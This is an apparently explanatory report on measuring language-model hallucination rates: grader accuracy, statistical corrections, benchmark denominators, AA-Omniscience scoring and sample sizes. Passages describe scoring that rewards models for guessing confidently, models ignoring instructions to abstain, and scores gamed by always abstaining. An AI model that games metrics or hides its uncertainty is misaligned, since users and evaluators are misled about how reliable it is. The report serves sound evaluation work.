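The reliability of such figures depends on how accurate HHEM is. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested an open version of HHEM and other graders on four sets of human-labelled summaries. Several of these researchers work or worked at Vectara, which makes their unflattering results for Vectara's classifier more believable. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of hallucinated summaries that a grader catches and the share of sound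 summaries that it passes. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Grader | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open (classifier) | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6% | 65.8% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck (larger classifier) | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% | 73.5% |
| o3-mini-high (language model) | 82.6% | 83.2% | 75.6% | 63.3% | 76.2% |
| GPT-4o (language model) | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% | 77.4% |

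FaithBench is a harder test than those in the other columns because it uses articles on which automatic graders, including HHEM and GPT-4o, had disagreed. Vectara now uses a commercial version of HHEM that this test didn't cover, so the leaderboard may be more accurate than the first row suggests. The open version has only 110 million parameters and needs very little computing power, which helps when grading thousands of summaries.

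A leaderboard could still rank models correctly with a mediocre grader if the grader's mistakes fell evenly on all models. Tamber and colleagues checked this by ranking ten models by the number of hallucinations that people had found. The HHEM leaderboard put 16 of the 45 pairs of models in the opposite order from that ranking.

#### Language models as graders

A general language model used as a grader can handle paraphrase and follow a written definition of hallucination, but it costs more per answer than a classifier. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that a basic model grader was competitive with specialised detection methods on its long documents, though all of them left ample room for improvement.

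A grader without a reference or a search tool has to rely on its memory, and it may share the misconception it is supposed to catch. Search gives it current evidence but makes grading slower and more expensive, and the grader may miss a relevant page or rely on an unreliable one. The airline's grader should be given the refund policy, since a web search could easily turn up an old copy.

Examples also help a grader. Tamber and colleagues gave one other summaries of the same article, with the hallucinations that people had marked in them. On FaithBench this raised o3-mini-high's score from 68.8% with the best ordinary instructions to 84.0%. It caught 322 of 396 clear hallucinations and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 sound summaries. A vote among several models did no better than o3-mini-high alone. The method requires people to label summaries of every article first, which would be impractical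 for a public leaderboard that keeps adding articles. It suits the airline well, since the testers there ask the same refund questions every time and could give the grader last quarter's replies with a refund clerk's corrections.

### One man's biography as the reference

In *MonperrusBench* (2026), software researcher Martin Monperrus asked each model for his biography and checked the results by hand. This avoided the problem of wrong references because he knew the facts of his own life. The paper reports 29 models, but its results table lists 33. Thirteen of the 33 made no false statements, while gpt-oss-20b made at least ten, including an invented career timeline.

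These are counts of errors, not hallucination rates, and longer answers have more chances to be wrong. GPT-5-nano wrote the shortest biography and made no errors, while gpt-oss-20b wrote the longest, about eight times as long, and made the most. Counting errors takes judgement even with a perfect reference. For example, the paper's text lists eight errors for GPT-4, but its table lists seven.

Monperrus then tested whether language models could do the grading, using three measures:

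- Precision is the share of a grader's flags that are real errors.
- Recall is the share of real errors that the grader flags.
- F1 combines them: F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

F1 runs from 0 to 1, and low precision or low recall lowers it. The best of the five graders, Gemini 3 Pro, had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.875, for an F1 of 0.93. GPT-5.2 found the same share of the errors, but about a third of its flags were wrong, so its F1 was 0.74. GPT-4o-mini had an F1 of just 0.29.

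The 0.93 is less impressive than it sounds because Monperrus gave the graders a list of all the false statements he had found, so they only had to recognise them in a text. Gemini 3 Pro made four errors when it wrote a biography of him, so it would probably have been a poor grader without the list. Monperrus points out that this method can't find new errors. The airline could still use it for retesting, by keeping a list of false statements its assistant has made and having a model search new replies for them.

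### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Precision depends partly on how common errors are, so a grader's precision on one test is weak evidence of its precision on the next. Sensitivity and specificity separate the grader's skill from the error rate. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of false answers that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of sound answers that it passes.

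The flagged answers are a mixture of real errors and false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests, and which Indeed's *Calibrating LLM-Based Population Estimates with Human Validation* (2026) derives in this way for language models that classify records:

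true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader flags 8% of the assistant's answers as false, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The estimated share of false answers is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.03 ÷ 0.85, which is about 3.5%. In 1,000 answers, about 35 are false, and the grader catches 32 of them. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 965 sound answers, or about 48. So 60% of its flags are wrong, although it judges about 95% of all answers correctly.

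False alarms outnumber correct flags because sound answers are far more common than false ones. The same may have happened with HalluPeer's flagged passages. When errors are rare, specificity therefore affects the estimate much more than sensitivity does. With the observed rate still at 8%, a specificity of 0.97 would raise the estimate to 5.7%, and 0.93 would lower it to 1.2%. Changing the sensitivity to 0.80 or 1.00 would move it only to 4.0% or 3.2%.

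If the errors are rare enough, it may be simpler to have a person recheck every flag. In the airline's major policy cell, with 300 questions and a true rate of 1%, this grader would flag about 18 answers, of which 15 would be false alarms. A refund clerk could review them in about an hour. Rechecking doesn't recover the errors the grader missed, but with a sensitivity of 0.90, the grader misses only one in ten.

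#### When nobody knows the grader's accuracy exactly

Testers have to estimate sensitivity and specificity, usually by having people label some answers and comparing their labels with the grader's. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to carry that uncertainty into the final result. ("LLM-as-a-judge" is the usual name for a language model used as a grader.) They count correct answers, so the formula below swaps the roles to count errors:

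standard error = √[*o*(1 − *o*)/*n* + (1 − *r*)² × *sp*(1 − *sp*)/*a* + *r*² × *se*(1 − *se*)/*b*] ÷ (*se* + *sp* − 1)

Here *o* is the observed rate, *r* the corrected rate, *se* the sensitivity, *sp* the specificity and *n* the number of test answers. The number of sound answers that people have labelled is *a*, and the number of false ones is *b*. The corrected rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives an approximate 95% confidence interval, which Lee and colleagues refine with small adjustments.

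If the same 8% comes from 1,000 test answers, with human labels for 200 sound answers and 50 false ones, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 7.5%. Nearly three-quarters of the variance comes from the 200 sound answers. Running a million more questions would only narrow the margin of error from about 4.0 points to 3.4, while labelling 2,000 sound answers would narrow it to about 2.3. Lee and colleagues advise labelling a small pilot set first, perhaps ten answers of each kind, and using the results to decide how to divide the remaining effort.

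The formula can also produce a negative rate. With a specificity of 0.90, an observed rate of 8% would give −2.5%. The tester should then suspect that the grader is more accurate than the labels suggested, or that the test was too small.

Testers can instead use prediction-powered inference, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* compares with the formula. In its simplest version, people label a sample of the answers under test. The tester takes the share they found false, adds the share the grader flagged in the whole test, and subtracts the share it flagged in the sample. If people find 4% false in the sample, and the grader flags 9% of the sample and 8% of the whole test, the estimate is 4% + (8% − 9%), or 3%. Lee and colleagues warn that such methods can be biased if the labelled answers differ in kind from the rest. Their own formula still works in that case,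 provided that the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

### Graders that are less accurate on some models

That condition often fails when a tester compares two models. Suppose Assistant A is wrong 4% of the time and Assistant B 3%. The grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 for both, but it wrongly flags more of B's correct replies because they are longer, so its specificity is 0.95 for A and 0.91 for B. It will flag 8.4% of A's replies and 11.4% of B's. If the airline measured the grader's accuracy only on A and used it to correct both results, it would get 4.0% for A and 7.6% for B, so B would appear to be wrong almost twice as often as A when it is actually wrong less often.

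*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of such a reversal. Two language models graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic subjects. Fiedler measured each grader's quality by sensitivity + specificity − 1, the formula's denominator, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that is guessing. In mathematics, the graders were about equally good on both models' answers. In biology, one of the graders, Mistral Large, scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. A correction that used one set of accuracy figures for both models ranked the wrong model higher, with high confidence.

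Dividing by such a small number also magnifies any error in the estimates. In Fiedler's simulations, when the grader's accuracy differed enough between the two models, the corrected comparison was worse than the uncorrected one. Prediction-powered inference was more stable because it uses labels for each model's own answers. Fiedler recommends checking the grader on every model in a comparison before sharing a correction between them, which reduces the labour saved by sharing.

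Testers also worry that a grader might favour models from its own developer. In biology, Fiedler's second grader, Gemma 4 31B, distinguished right answers from wrong ones much less well for Gemma 3, from the same developer, (0.18) than for Qwen (0.53). Mistral Large, from another company, had the same difficulty, so Gemma 3's biology answers were probably harder to grade. Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark guards against favouritism by combining graders from three companies. This helps if the graders' biases differ, but not if all three overrate the same confident style.

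### Errors written for the test

To measure a grader's sensitivity, testers need examples of false answers. Natural ones are rare and take time to find, so many benchmarks use ones written by a language model. In *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, Marín (2026) argues that these written examples make detectors look better than they are. Marín tested a simple detector that measures how close two texts are in meaning. It succeeds if the correct answer is closer to the question than the false one is, so guessing would succeed half the time.

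Four versions of this detector succeeded 88% to 97% of the time on false answers that ChatGPT had written for a benchmark called HaluEval, but only 69% to 78% of the time on 212 false answers that a non-expert had made up from memory. Marín attributes the gap to detectable traces that a model leaves when told to write falsehoods.

In the same experiment, Marín also had a Claude model write false answers to the same 212 questions, and the detectors succeeded on 73% to 76% of those. Machine authorship alone therefore can't explain the high scores on HaluEval, whose true and false answers were much less alike. The 212 human-written answers also came from one person, whose guesses may not resemble a model's natural errors. Still, the drop is large enough that a detector's score on one set of planted errors can't be assumed to hold for another.

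The detectors did worst in fields where a false answer keeps the form of the true one and changes a detail. They succeeded 57% of the time there, compared with 88% in fields where a wrong answer uses the wrong vocabulary. This kind of detector would probably be almost useless for refund limits, because "You have 90 days" differs from "You have 30 days" by one number.

A confident tone can also mislead a grader. Marín tested an entailment classifier, a model trained to decide whether one text follows from another, on TruthfulQA without giving it any source documents. It rated false answers above truthful ones in about 69% of comparisons. The truthful answers tended to be longer and more hedged than the false ones. A grader with this bias would give an assistant higher scores for leaving out warnings.

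In *HalluScan*, Cherif (2026) found something similar when testing six detection methods on 600 replies from small models, with at most 3 billion parameters. Three of the methods, including a language model used as a grader, tended to give correct answers higher hallucination scores than false ones. The best method ranked a false answer above a correct one only 69% of the time. Graders may well do better on the output of larger models, but a tester can check for a reversed score in an afternoon with a few dozen labelled replies, and shouldn't use any grader without doing so.

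### Claims that nobody can settle

Some claims still can't be verified because the policy doesn't cover the subject, the search for evidence failed, or the claim is too vague to check, like "refunds are usually quick". Many graders have no separate verdict for these. *HALoGEN* counts anything its verifier can't support as a hallucination, including true additions to a summary, and Norman and colleagues' definition of hallucination also includes unverified statements.

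If testers keep "unverifiable" as a third verdict, they can report a range for the share of false claims. Suppose that of 1,000 claims, 920 are supported, 30 are contradicted and 50 are unverifiable. Between 3% and 8% of the claims are then false, assuming the other verdicts are right. A single figure would rest on a hidden assumption about the 50 unverifiable claims. A second search might settle some of them and narrow the range.

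Experts can also disagree when the evidence is in front of them. FaithBench's annotators could label a hallucination "unwanted", "benign" (absent from the article but supported by general knowledge) or "questionable". Tamber and colleagues gave each summary the most severe label that a majority of annotators had chosen. Of 750 summaries, 396 were unwanted, 84 benign, 67 questionable and 203 consistent with the article. The hallucination rate is 53% if only the unwanted ones count and 73% if all three kinds do. The articles were deliberately difficult, so the gap would usually be smaller, but better automatic grading would not close it. Tamber and colleagues excluded the benign and questionable summaries when they measured the graders' accuracy, so the 84% applies only to the clearer cases.

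Two people should therefore independently label at least part of any human-graded sample, and the testers should report how often the two labels matched before any discussion. If the labels differ because one person overlooked a sentence in the policy, that person can correct the label. If two refund clerks read the policy differently, for instance on whether reissuing a ticket restarts the 30 days, the policy is ambiguous and neither label is a mistake. The testers should then ask the airline to clarify the rule, and leave the question out of the hallucination rate until it does.

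## Calculating the rate

After grading, a tester knows how many answers were right, how many were wrong and how often the model abstained. Testers differ on what to divide by when turning these counts into a rate. Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions. Model A gets 600 right and 100 wrong, and abstains on 300. Model B gets 920 right and 70 wrong, and abstains on 10.

| Wrong answers as a share of | Model A | Model B |
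|---|---|---|
| All questions | 100 in 1,000, or 10% | 70 in 1,000, or 7% |
| Attempted questions | 100 in 700, or 14.3% | 70 in 990, or 7.1% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 100 in 400, or 25% | 70 in 80, or 87.5% |

An airline that wants to know what share of its customers' questions will get a false answer should divide the number of false answers by the number of all questions. A customer deciding whether to trust an answer needs the number of false answers divided by the number of questions the model attempted. Dividing instead by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined, measures how often it gives a false answer when it doesn't give the right one. This rate is low for Model A, which usually responds "I don't know" in such cases, and high for Model B, which nearly always guesses.

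On these 1,000 questions, Model B is still the better choice for almost anyone, because it gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Its 87.5% rate covers only the 80 questions it didn't answer correctly, and that rate can rise as the model improves. If Model B learned the answers to the 10 questions it declined, it would have 930 right answers and still 70 wrong ones, but its rate would be 100%.

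The 87.5% helps predict how often Model B will give false answers when questions are harder. Suppose the airline's customers ask about obscure fares, and each model knows only 30% of the answers. If the models guess as often as before when they don't know the answer, Model B will give false answers to about 61% of all the questions (87.5% of the 70% it doesn't know) and Model A to about 18%.

Anyone who knows a model's accuracy, the share of all questions it gets right, can convert one rate into another:

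wrong share of all questions = rate on questions not answered correctly × (1 − accuracy)

### Errors per claim

For long replies, the denominator can also be the number of claims instead of the number of replies. If each claim has a 2% chance of being false, and the errors are independent, a reply with 20 claims has a 33% chance of containing at least one false claim (1 − 0.98^20). A company that counts false claims could therefore advertise a rate of 2%, while one that counts replies containing any false claim could advertise 33% for identical replies.

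Errors are rarely independent, since one wrong date can lead to several more. In 100 replies of 20 claims each, a 2% rate means 40 false claims. These could be spread across 40 replies or make up every claim in as few as two. The rate per claim therefore doesn't show how many customers an assistant misled.

Padding a reply with true claims also lowers the per-claim rate. Two of the four claims in the earlier refund reply were contradicted or unsupported. If the assistant added 16 true but useless claims about the airline, the rate would fall from 50% to 10%, even though the customer would still miss the deadline.

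Testers who combine several replies also choose whether to pool the claims or average the replies' rates. Suppose a short reply has one false claim out of two, and a long reply has none out of 18. Pooling the claims gives 1 in 20, or 5%, while averaging 50% and 0% gives 25%.

### How AA-Omniscience scores models

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, publishes a hallucination rate whose denominator is the number of questions a model didn't answer correctly. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the test behind it. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the natural sciences, engineering and mathematics. A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative publications and removed ambiguous or easy ones. Each question has a short,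 exact answer, such as 24.8 for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place.

Models answer from memory, without search or documents. The prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Another language model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For the coal question, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If a model says it doesn't know but suggests two possible answers, the reply counts as not attempted, so a model can avoid the penalty by labelling its guesses as guesses (called "expressed uncertainty" earlier).

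If *c* is the number of correct answers, *p* the partially correct, *i* the incorrect and *a* the abstentions, the three main measures are:

accuracy = *c* ÷ (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i* ÷ (*p* + *i* + *a*)

Omniscience Index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) ÷ (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

The index runs from −100 to 100 and is zero when a model gives as many wrong answers as right ones. Model A would score 50 and Model B 85. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8.

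The table shows that higher accuracy on the original questions does not always come with a lower hallucination rate. The last two columns can be calculated from the first two. The figures for the two oldest models come from Jackson and colleagues, and those for the Fable models come from Artificial Analysis (2026). The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro joined the list within days of the launch and immediately ranked first on the index.

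| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong share of all questions | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | −6 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 88% | 40% | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4% | 63.6% | 22.0% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2% | 72.6% | 23.8% | 43 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude Fable 5.1 gave false answers to a similar share of all questions, but Fable 5.1's hallucination rate was nearly three times as high. Fable 5.1 answered four times as many questions correctly as Haiku, which gave more wrong answers than right ones. A buyer who sorted this table by hallucination rate would still put Haiku first.

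Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions. It answered about 24% of all questions incorrectly, which was 25% of those it attempted and 73% of those it didn't get right. Compared with Fable 5, it gave about 18 more right answers and about 18 more wrong ones per 1,000 questions, so the index didn't change.

Artificial Analysis replaced the question set in October 2026. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions on the same 42 topics. The company dropped questions that had become too easy, removed the 600 it had published, corrected faulty ones and added new ones. Scores from the two versions aren't comparable, and most models score lower on the new one. The index is now called the Net Score.

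Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting currently leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page on both accuracy (79%) and Net Score (67). The gap between the two scores means it answered about 12% of all the questions wrongly. That is roughly 57% of the questions it didn't get right, so the leading model has a hallucination rate that looks very high on its own. Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates, both 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%.

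### What the 4.2% for Gemini 4 Carbon means

*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reported that the model hallucinates "4.2% of the time". Artificial Analysis, however, defines the rate as a share of the questions that a model didn't answer correctly. Voss adds that this was the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of questions correctly, so the model didn't answer correctly on at most 55%. It therefore hallucinated on at most about 2.3% of all questions (4.2% of 55%), and the misreading made it look worse than it was.

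More often, the mistake exaggerates the problem, and by a much larger margin. Voss also writes that Grok 4.2 hallucinated on roughly 22% of questions, but the 22% that Artificial Analysis listed for Grok 4.20 in April 2026 has the same narrower denominator. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the rate as wrong answers divided by all answers. It then gives Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, which under that definition would add up to 142% of the questions.

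The arrowtsx.dev blog post *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) explains the denominator correctly, but then wrongly concludes from rates of 86% and 28% that GPT-5.5 "hallucinates 3x more" than GLM-5.2. GPT-5.5 would give three times as many false answers only if both models got the same number of questions right.

Gemini 4 Carbon has a low rate but answers fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.2, which has the three highest Net Scores, all 64 or more, at different settings. Because Carbon makes so few errors and scores no higher than these, its accuracy can be at most about 66%. Out of 1,000 questions, Carbon would get between 450 and 660 right and 14 to 23 wrong, while Fable 5.2 would get 790 right and 120 wrong. The better choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the good a right one does.

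### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Kalai and colleagues argue that this scoring makes hallucination persist after post-training. If a model has any chance of guessing correctly, its expected score for guessing is above zero, while its score for "I don't know" is zero. Guessing is therefore always the better strategy, as it is for a student taking a multiple-choice exam with no penalty for errors.

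Suppose Model A's developer trained it to guess on the 300 questions it had declined, and it got 90 of them right. Its accuracy would rise from 60% to 69% and it would move up the leaderboard, but its false answers would rise from 100 to 310.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, though its marking guide may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. They doubt that adding more hallucination tests will help while developers compete mainly on benchmarks like these. Giving a model search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because when the search fails, guessing still scores better than abstaining.

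Their remedy is to change the scoring of the main benchmarks and announce the change in each question. The tester picks a confidence threshold *t* and tells the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. For a model whose answer has a probability *q* of being right:

expected score = *q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

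This is above zero exactly when *q* is greater than *t*, so a model maximises its score by following the instruction.

With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues print the penalty as 2, but their formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, answering would be worthwhile at any confidence above 67%.) If an answer has an 80% chance of being right, its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model should give it. At 60%, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. Model A would score 600 − 300 = 300 points in its original form and 690 − 930 = −240 if it guessed on everything, so guessing now lowers its score instead of raising it.

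Changing *t* can also change which model scores higher. At *t* = 0.5, where a wrong answer loses 1 point, Fable 5.2 scores higher than Gemini 4 Carbon. At *t* = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, and Fable 5.2's 120 errors would bring its score down to −290 points per 1,000 questions. Carbon would score at least 240. This comparison is somewhat unfair to Fable 5.2, which might have abstained more if the prompt had stated a 9-point penalty.

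### Can a threshold work in practice?

A model may ignore the threshold, as DeepSeek-V3 ignored the instruction to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew. AA-Omniscience gives all models a similar instruction, yet DeepSeek V4 Pro had a hallucination rate of 94%, according to arrowtsx.dev. Neither prompt stated a penalty, and stating a number might work better than making a general request. But the model also has to estimate its confidence accurately. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, in which confidence matched accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. If a model is 85% confident in answers that are right only 60% of the time, it will follow the instruction and still lose an average of 0.6 points per answer.

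Some evidence points in the other direction, since confabulations made up a much smaller share of errors in Kim and colleagues' experiment once an instruction permitted "I don't know". Testers can also easily check whether a model responds to a specific threshold by asking it the same questions with *t* set at 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. As the threshold rises, the model should answer fewer questions and get a larger share of those right. If only 80% of its answers are right at *t* = 0.9, it is overconfident or isn't following the instruction.

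Penalties also suppress useful guesses. A programmer who can try a suggested fix in ten seconds may want an answer that has a 40% chance of working, but a customer asking about a refund deadline probably doesn't. The method allows a different threshold for each use, but a public benchmark has to choose one or report several. Jackson and colleagues considered reducing AA-Omniscience's penalty from 1 point to 0.5, which corresponds to a threshold of one-third. A model that answered everything and got half right would then score 25 instead of 0.

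A more serious problem is that a model can score well by declining to answer. A model that abstained from every question would have scored 0 on the original Omniscience Index, enough for fourth place out of 36, though every model tested attempted at least 42% of the questions. The hallucination rate is much easier to game, because constant abstention gives a perfect 0%. In September 2026, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page was 1%, achieved by MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model with limited knowledge. A hallucination rate should therefore be reported with the model's accuracy, or at least with the share of questions it attempted.

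#### What has changed since 2025

Two months after Kalai and colleagues published their remedy, Artificial Analysis adopted part of it in AA-Omniscience. The test's penalty of 1 point matches a threshold of 0.5, but neither number appears in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues also thought a separate hallucination test like this one would be too weak an incentive by itself. Artificial Analysis has since given the test more influence by including it in its Intelligence Index, a combined score for overall ability. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate counts for 5%.

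This weighting treats guessing differently from the Net Score. Model A would earn 9.75 of the 15 available points and Model B about 9.8, although their Net Scores are 50 and 85. A model that always abstained would earn 5 points. Other parts of the Intelligence Index still reward guessing. HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 difficult academic questions, prompts the model to state its confidence but scores only whether the answer is right.

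Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88% in November 2025, and Gemini 4 Argon's is now 4%. The different questions are unlikely to explain such a large drop. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes the model's gains on the Intelligence Index partly to fewer hallucinations. This fits the prediction that developers will reduce guessing once a prominent score penalises it, though Google may have had other reasons. Anthropic's rate rose between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 under the same scoring, so the incentive doesn't affect every developer the same way.

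### Weighting errors by severity

All the rates so far treat one wrong answer like any other. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and say that an ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm but would be impractical for a general benchmark. It is more practical for a single product, where the tester can give each level of severity a weight:

severity-weighted rate = (sum of the weights of all errors) ÷ number of questions

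Suppose the airline tests two more models on 1,000 questions and gives minor errors a weight of 1, moderate errors 5 and major errors 20.

| | Minor errors | Moderate errors | Major errors | Ordinary rate | Weighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 40 | 8 | 2 | 5% | 0.12 |
| Model D | 10 | 8 | 12 | 3% | 0.29 |

Model D makes fewer errors, but they cause more than twice as much harm by this measure. The weighted rate is the average harm per question, not a percentage, and it has no meaning without the weights. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, the two models would tie at 0.062. The result also depends heavily on a few major errors, so it can vary a lot by chance. The airline should choose the weights before it sees the results and publish the error counts as well.

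Estimating the cost of errors in money gives the weights a firmer basis and can also set the confidence threshold. Suppose a right answer saves the airline and its customer $10 compared with passing the question to staff, and a wrong answer about a deadline costs $40. The penalty should then be 4 points, giving a threshold of 0.8 (since 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4). If an error about baggage labels costs $2, the penalty is 0.2 points and the threshold is about 0.17. The assistant should therefore answer questions about labels even when it is quite unsure, but pass questions about deadlines to staff when its confidence is below 0.8.

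Some benchmarks use a cut-off instead of weights. Harvey LAB-AA, which tests agents on 120 legal tasks, gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion. This suits legal work, where one invented case can discredit a whole brief. But it scores one material error the same as ten, and someone still has to decide which errors are material.

Even a well-chosen overall rate can hide differences between subjects. In the first AA-Omniscience results, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index overall and in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 did best on business questions. Grok 4 did best on health and on science, engineering and mathematics, so a hospital that chose a model by its overall index would have missed the best one for health questions. Grok 4 Fast was sixteenth overall but seventh in the sciences.

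## Sampling error and answers that change on repetition

Suppose the airline's tester picks 200 customer questions at random, asks the assistant each one once, and finds 10 false answers, a rate of 5%. Chance affects this rate in two ways. A different 200 questions might have included more that the assistant gets wrong. The assistant might also have answered the same 200 differently an hour later, because a model picks its words partly by chance. Adding new questions reduces both kinds of random error, while repeating the old ones reduces only the error from variation in the answers.

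### The margin around one rate

The standard error measures how much a rate typically varies from one random sample to the next. For a rate *p* found with *n* independent questions:

standard error = √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*]

For 10 errors in 200 questions, the measured error rate is 5% and its standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 200), or about 1.5 percentage points. The measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives an approximate 95% confidence interval, here about 2% to 8%. If the tester repeated the test many times with fresh questions, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many questions.

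The formula works poorly when errors are rare. An alternative, the Wilson interval, gives 2.7% to 9.0% for the same result. If the assistant makes no errors in 300 answers, the simple formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the assistant never errs. A better approach is to find the highest true rate that could plausibly produce no errors. An assistant with a true rate of 1% has a 4.9% chance of answering 300 questions without an error (0.99^300), so a result with no errors rules out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. This upper limit is approximately 3 ÷ *n* for *n* questions, and the question counts in the airline's plan came from this approximation.

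A good assistant would often fail a test with those counts. One with a true rate of 0.5%, half the tolerated level, would have a 78% chance of making at least one error in 300 questions and so failing. To reach the same conclusion while tolerating one error, the tester needs about 475 questions, and to tolerate two, about 630. The airline should fix the number of questions and the number of tolerated errors in advance. If it kept adding questions until the assistant passed, a bad assistant would have many chances to pass by luck.

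### Comparing two quarterly tests

Suppose the assistant gives 12 false answers to 300 questions in spring (4%) and 18 to another 300 in summer (6%). A manager might report that hallucinations have risen by half. But the difference between two independent rates has its own standard error:

standard error of the difference = √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*]

The standard error of the change in hallucination rate is about 1.8 points here, so the 95% interval runs from a fall of 1.5 points to a rise of 5.5 points. The assistant may have become slightly better or much worse.

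To choose a large enough test, the tester sets two probabilities. The significance level is the chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, usually 5%. Power is the chance of detecting a real change of a given size, and 80% is a common target. The number of questions in each test is then approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power. For a rise from 4% to 6%, the formula gives about 1,860 questions in each test. With only 300, the power is about 20%, so the tester would miss the rise about four times out of five. A finding of "no significant change" from a test that small is therefore weak evidence that the rate has not risen. Detecting a larger rise, from 4% to 8%, takes about 550 questions in each test.

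Checking whether two confidence intervals overlap is a poor substitute for calculating the interval for the difference between the two rates. With 1,500 questions in each test, the intervals for rates of 4% and 6% would be about 3.0% to 5.0% and 4.8% to 7.2%. These overlap, but the interval for the difference is 0.4 to 3.6 points, which excludes zero.

If the tester compares each of the 11 cells in the airline's plan with last quarter's result at the 5% level, and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 43%. Dividing the 5% by 11 keeps the overall chance below 5%, but detecting a rise from 4% to 6% in any one cell would then take about 3,200 questions in that cell per test. Most companies would do better to choose a few cells to compare and treat surprises in the others as a reason to test again.

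#### Using the same questions again

Asking the same questions in both tests lowers the number needed, because a question that is hard in spring is usually hard in summer too. The comparison then depends only on the questions whose verdicts changed. If *b* is the share that went from right to wrong and *c* the share that went from wrong to right:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²] ÷ (*b* − *c*)²

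Suppose the rate rises from 4% to 6% because 3% of the questions went from right to wrong and 1% went from wrong to right. The tester then needs about 780 questions to detect the rise, instead of 1,860. If errors in the two tests were independent, the formula would give 1,860 again.

Reusing the same questions risks leakage. After the spring test, the questions are in the assistant's logs, and staff may correct the answers that failed. This helps customers who ask those questions, but the summer error rate on them will no longer represent the rate on other questions. To detect this, the tester could keep half the questions and replace the other half. If errors fall from 6% to 2% on the old questions and stay at 6% on the new ones, the assistant has probably improved only on the questions staff had seen.

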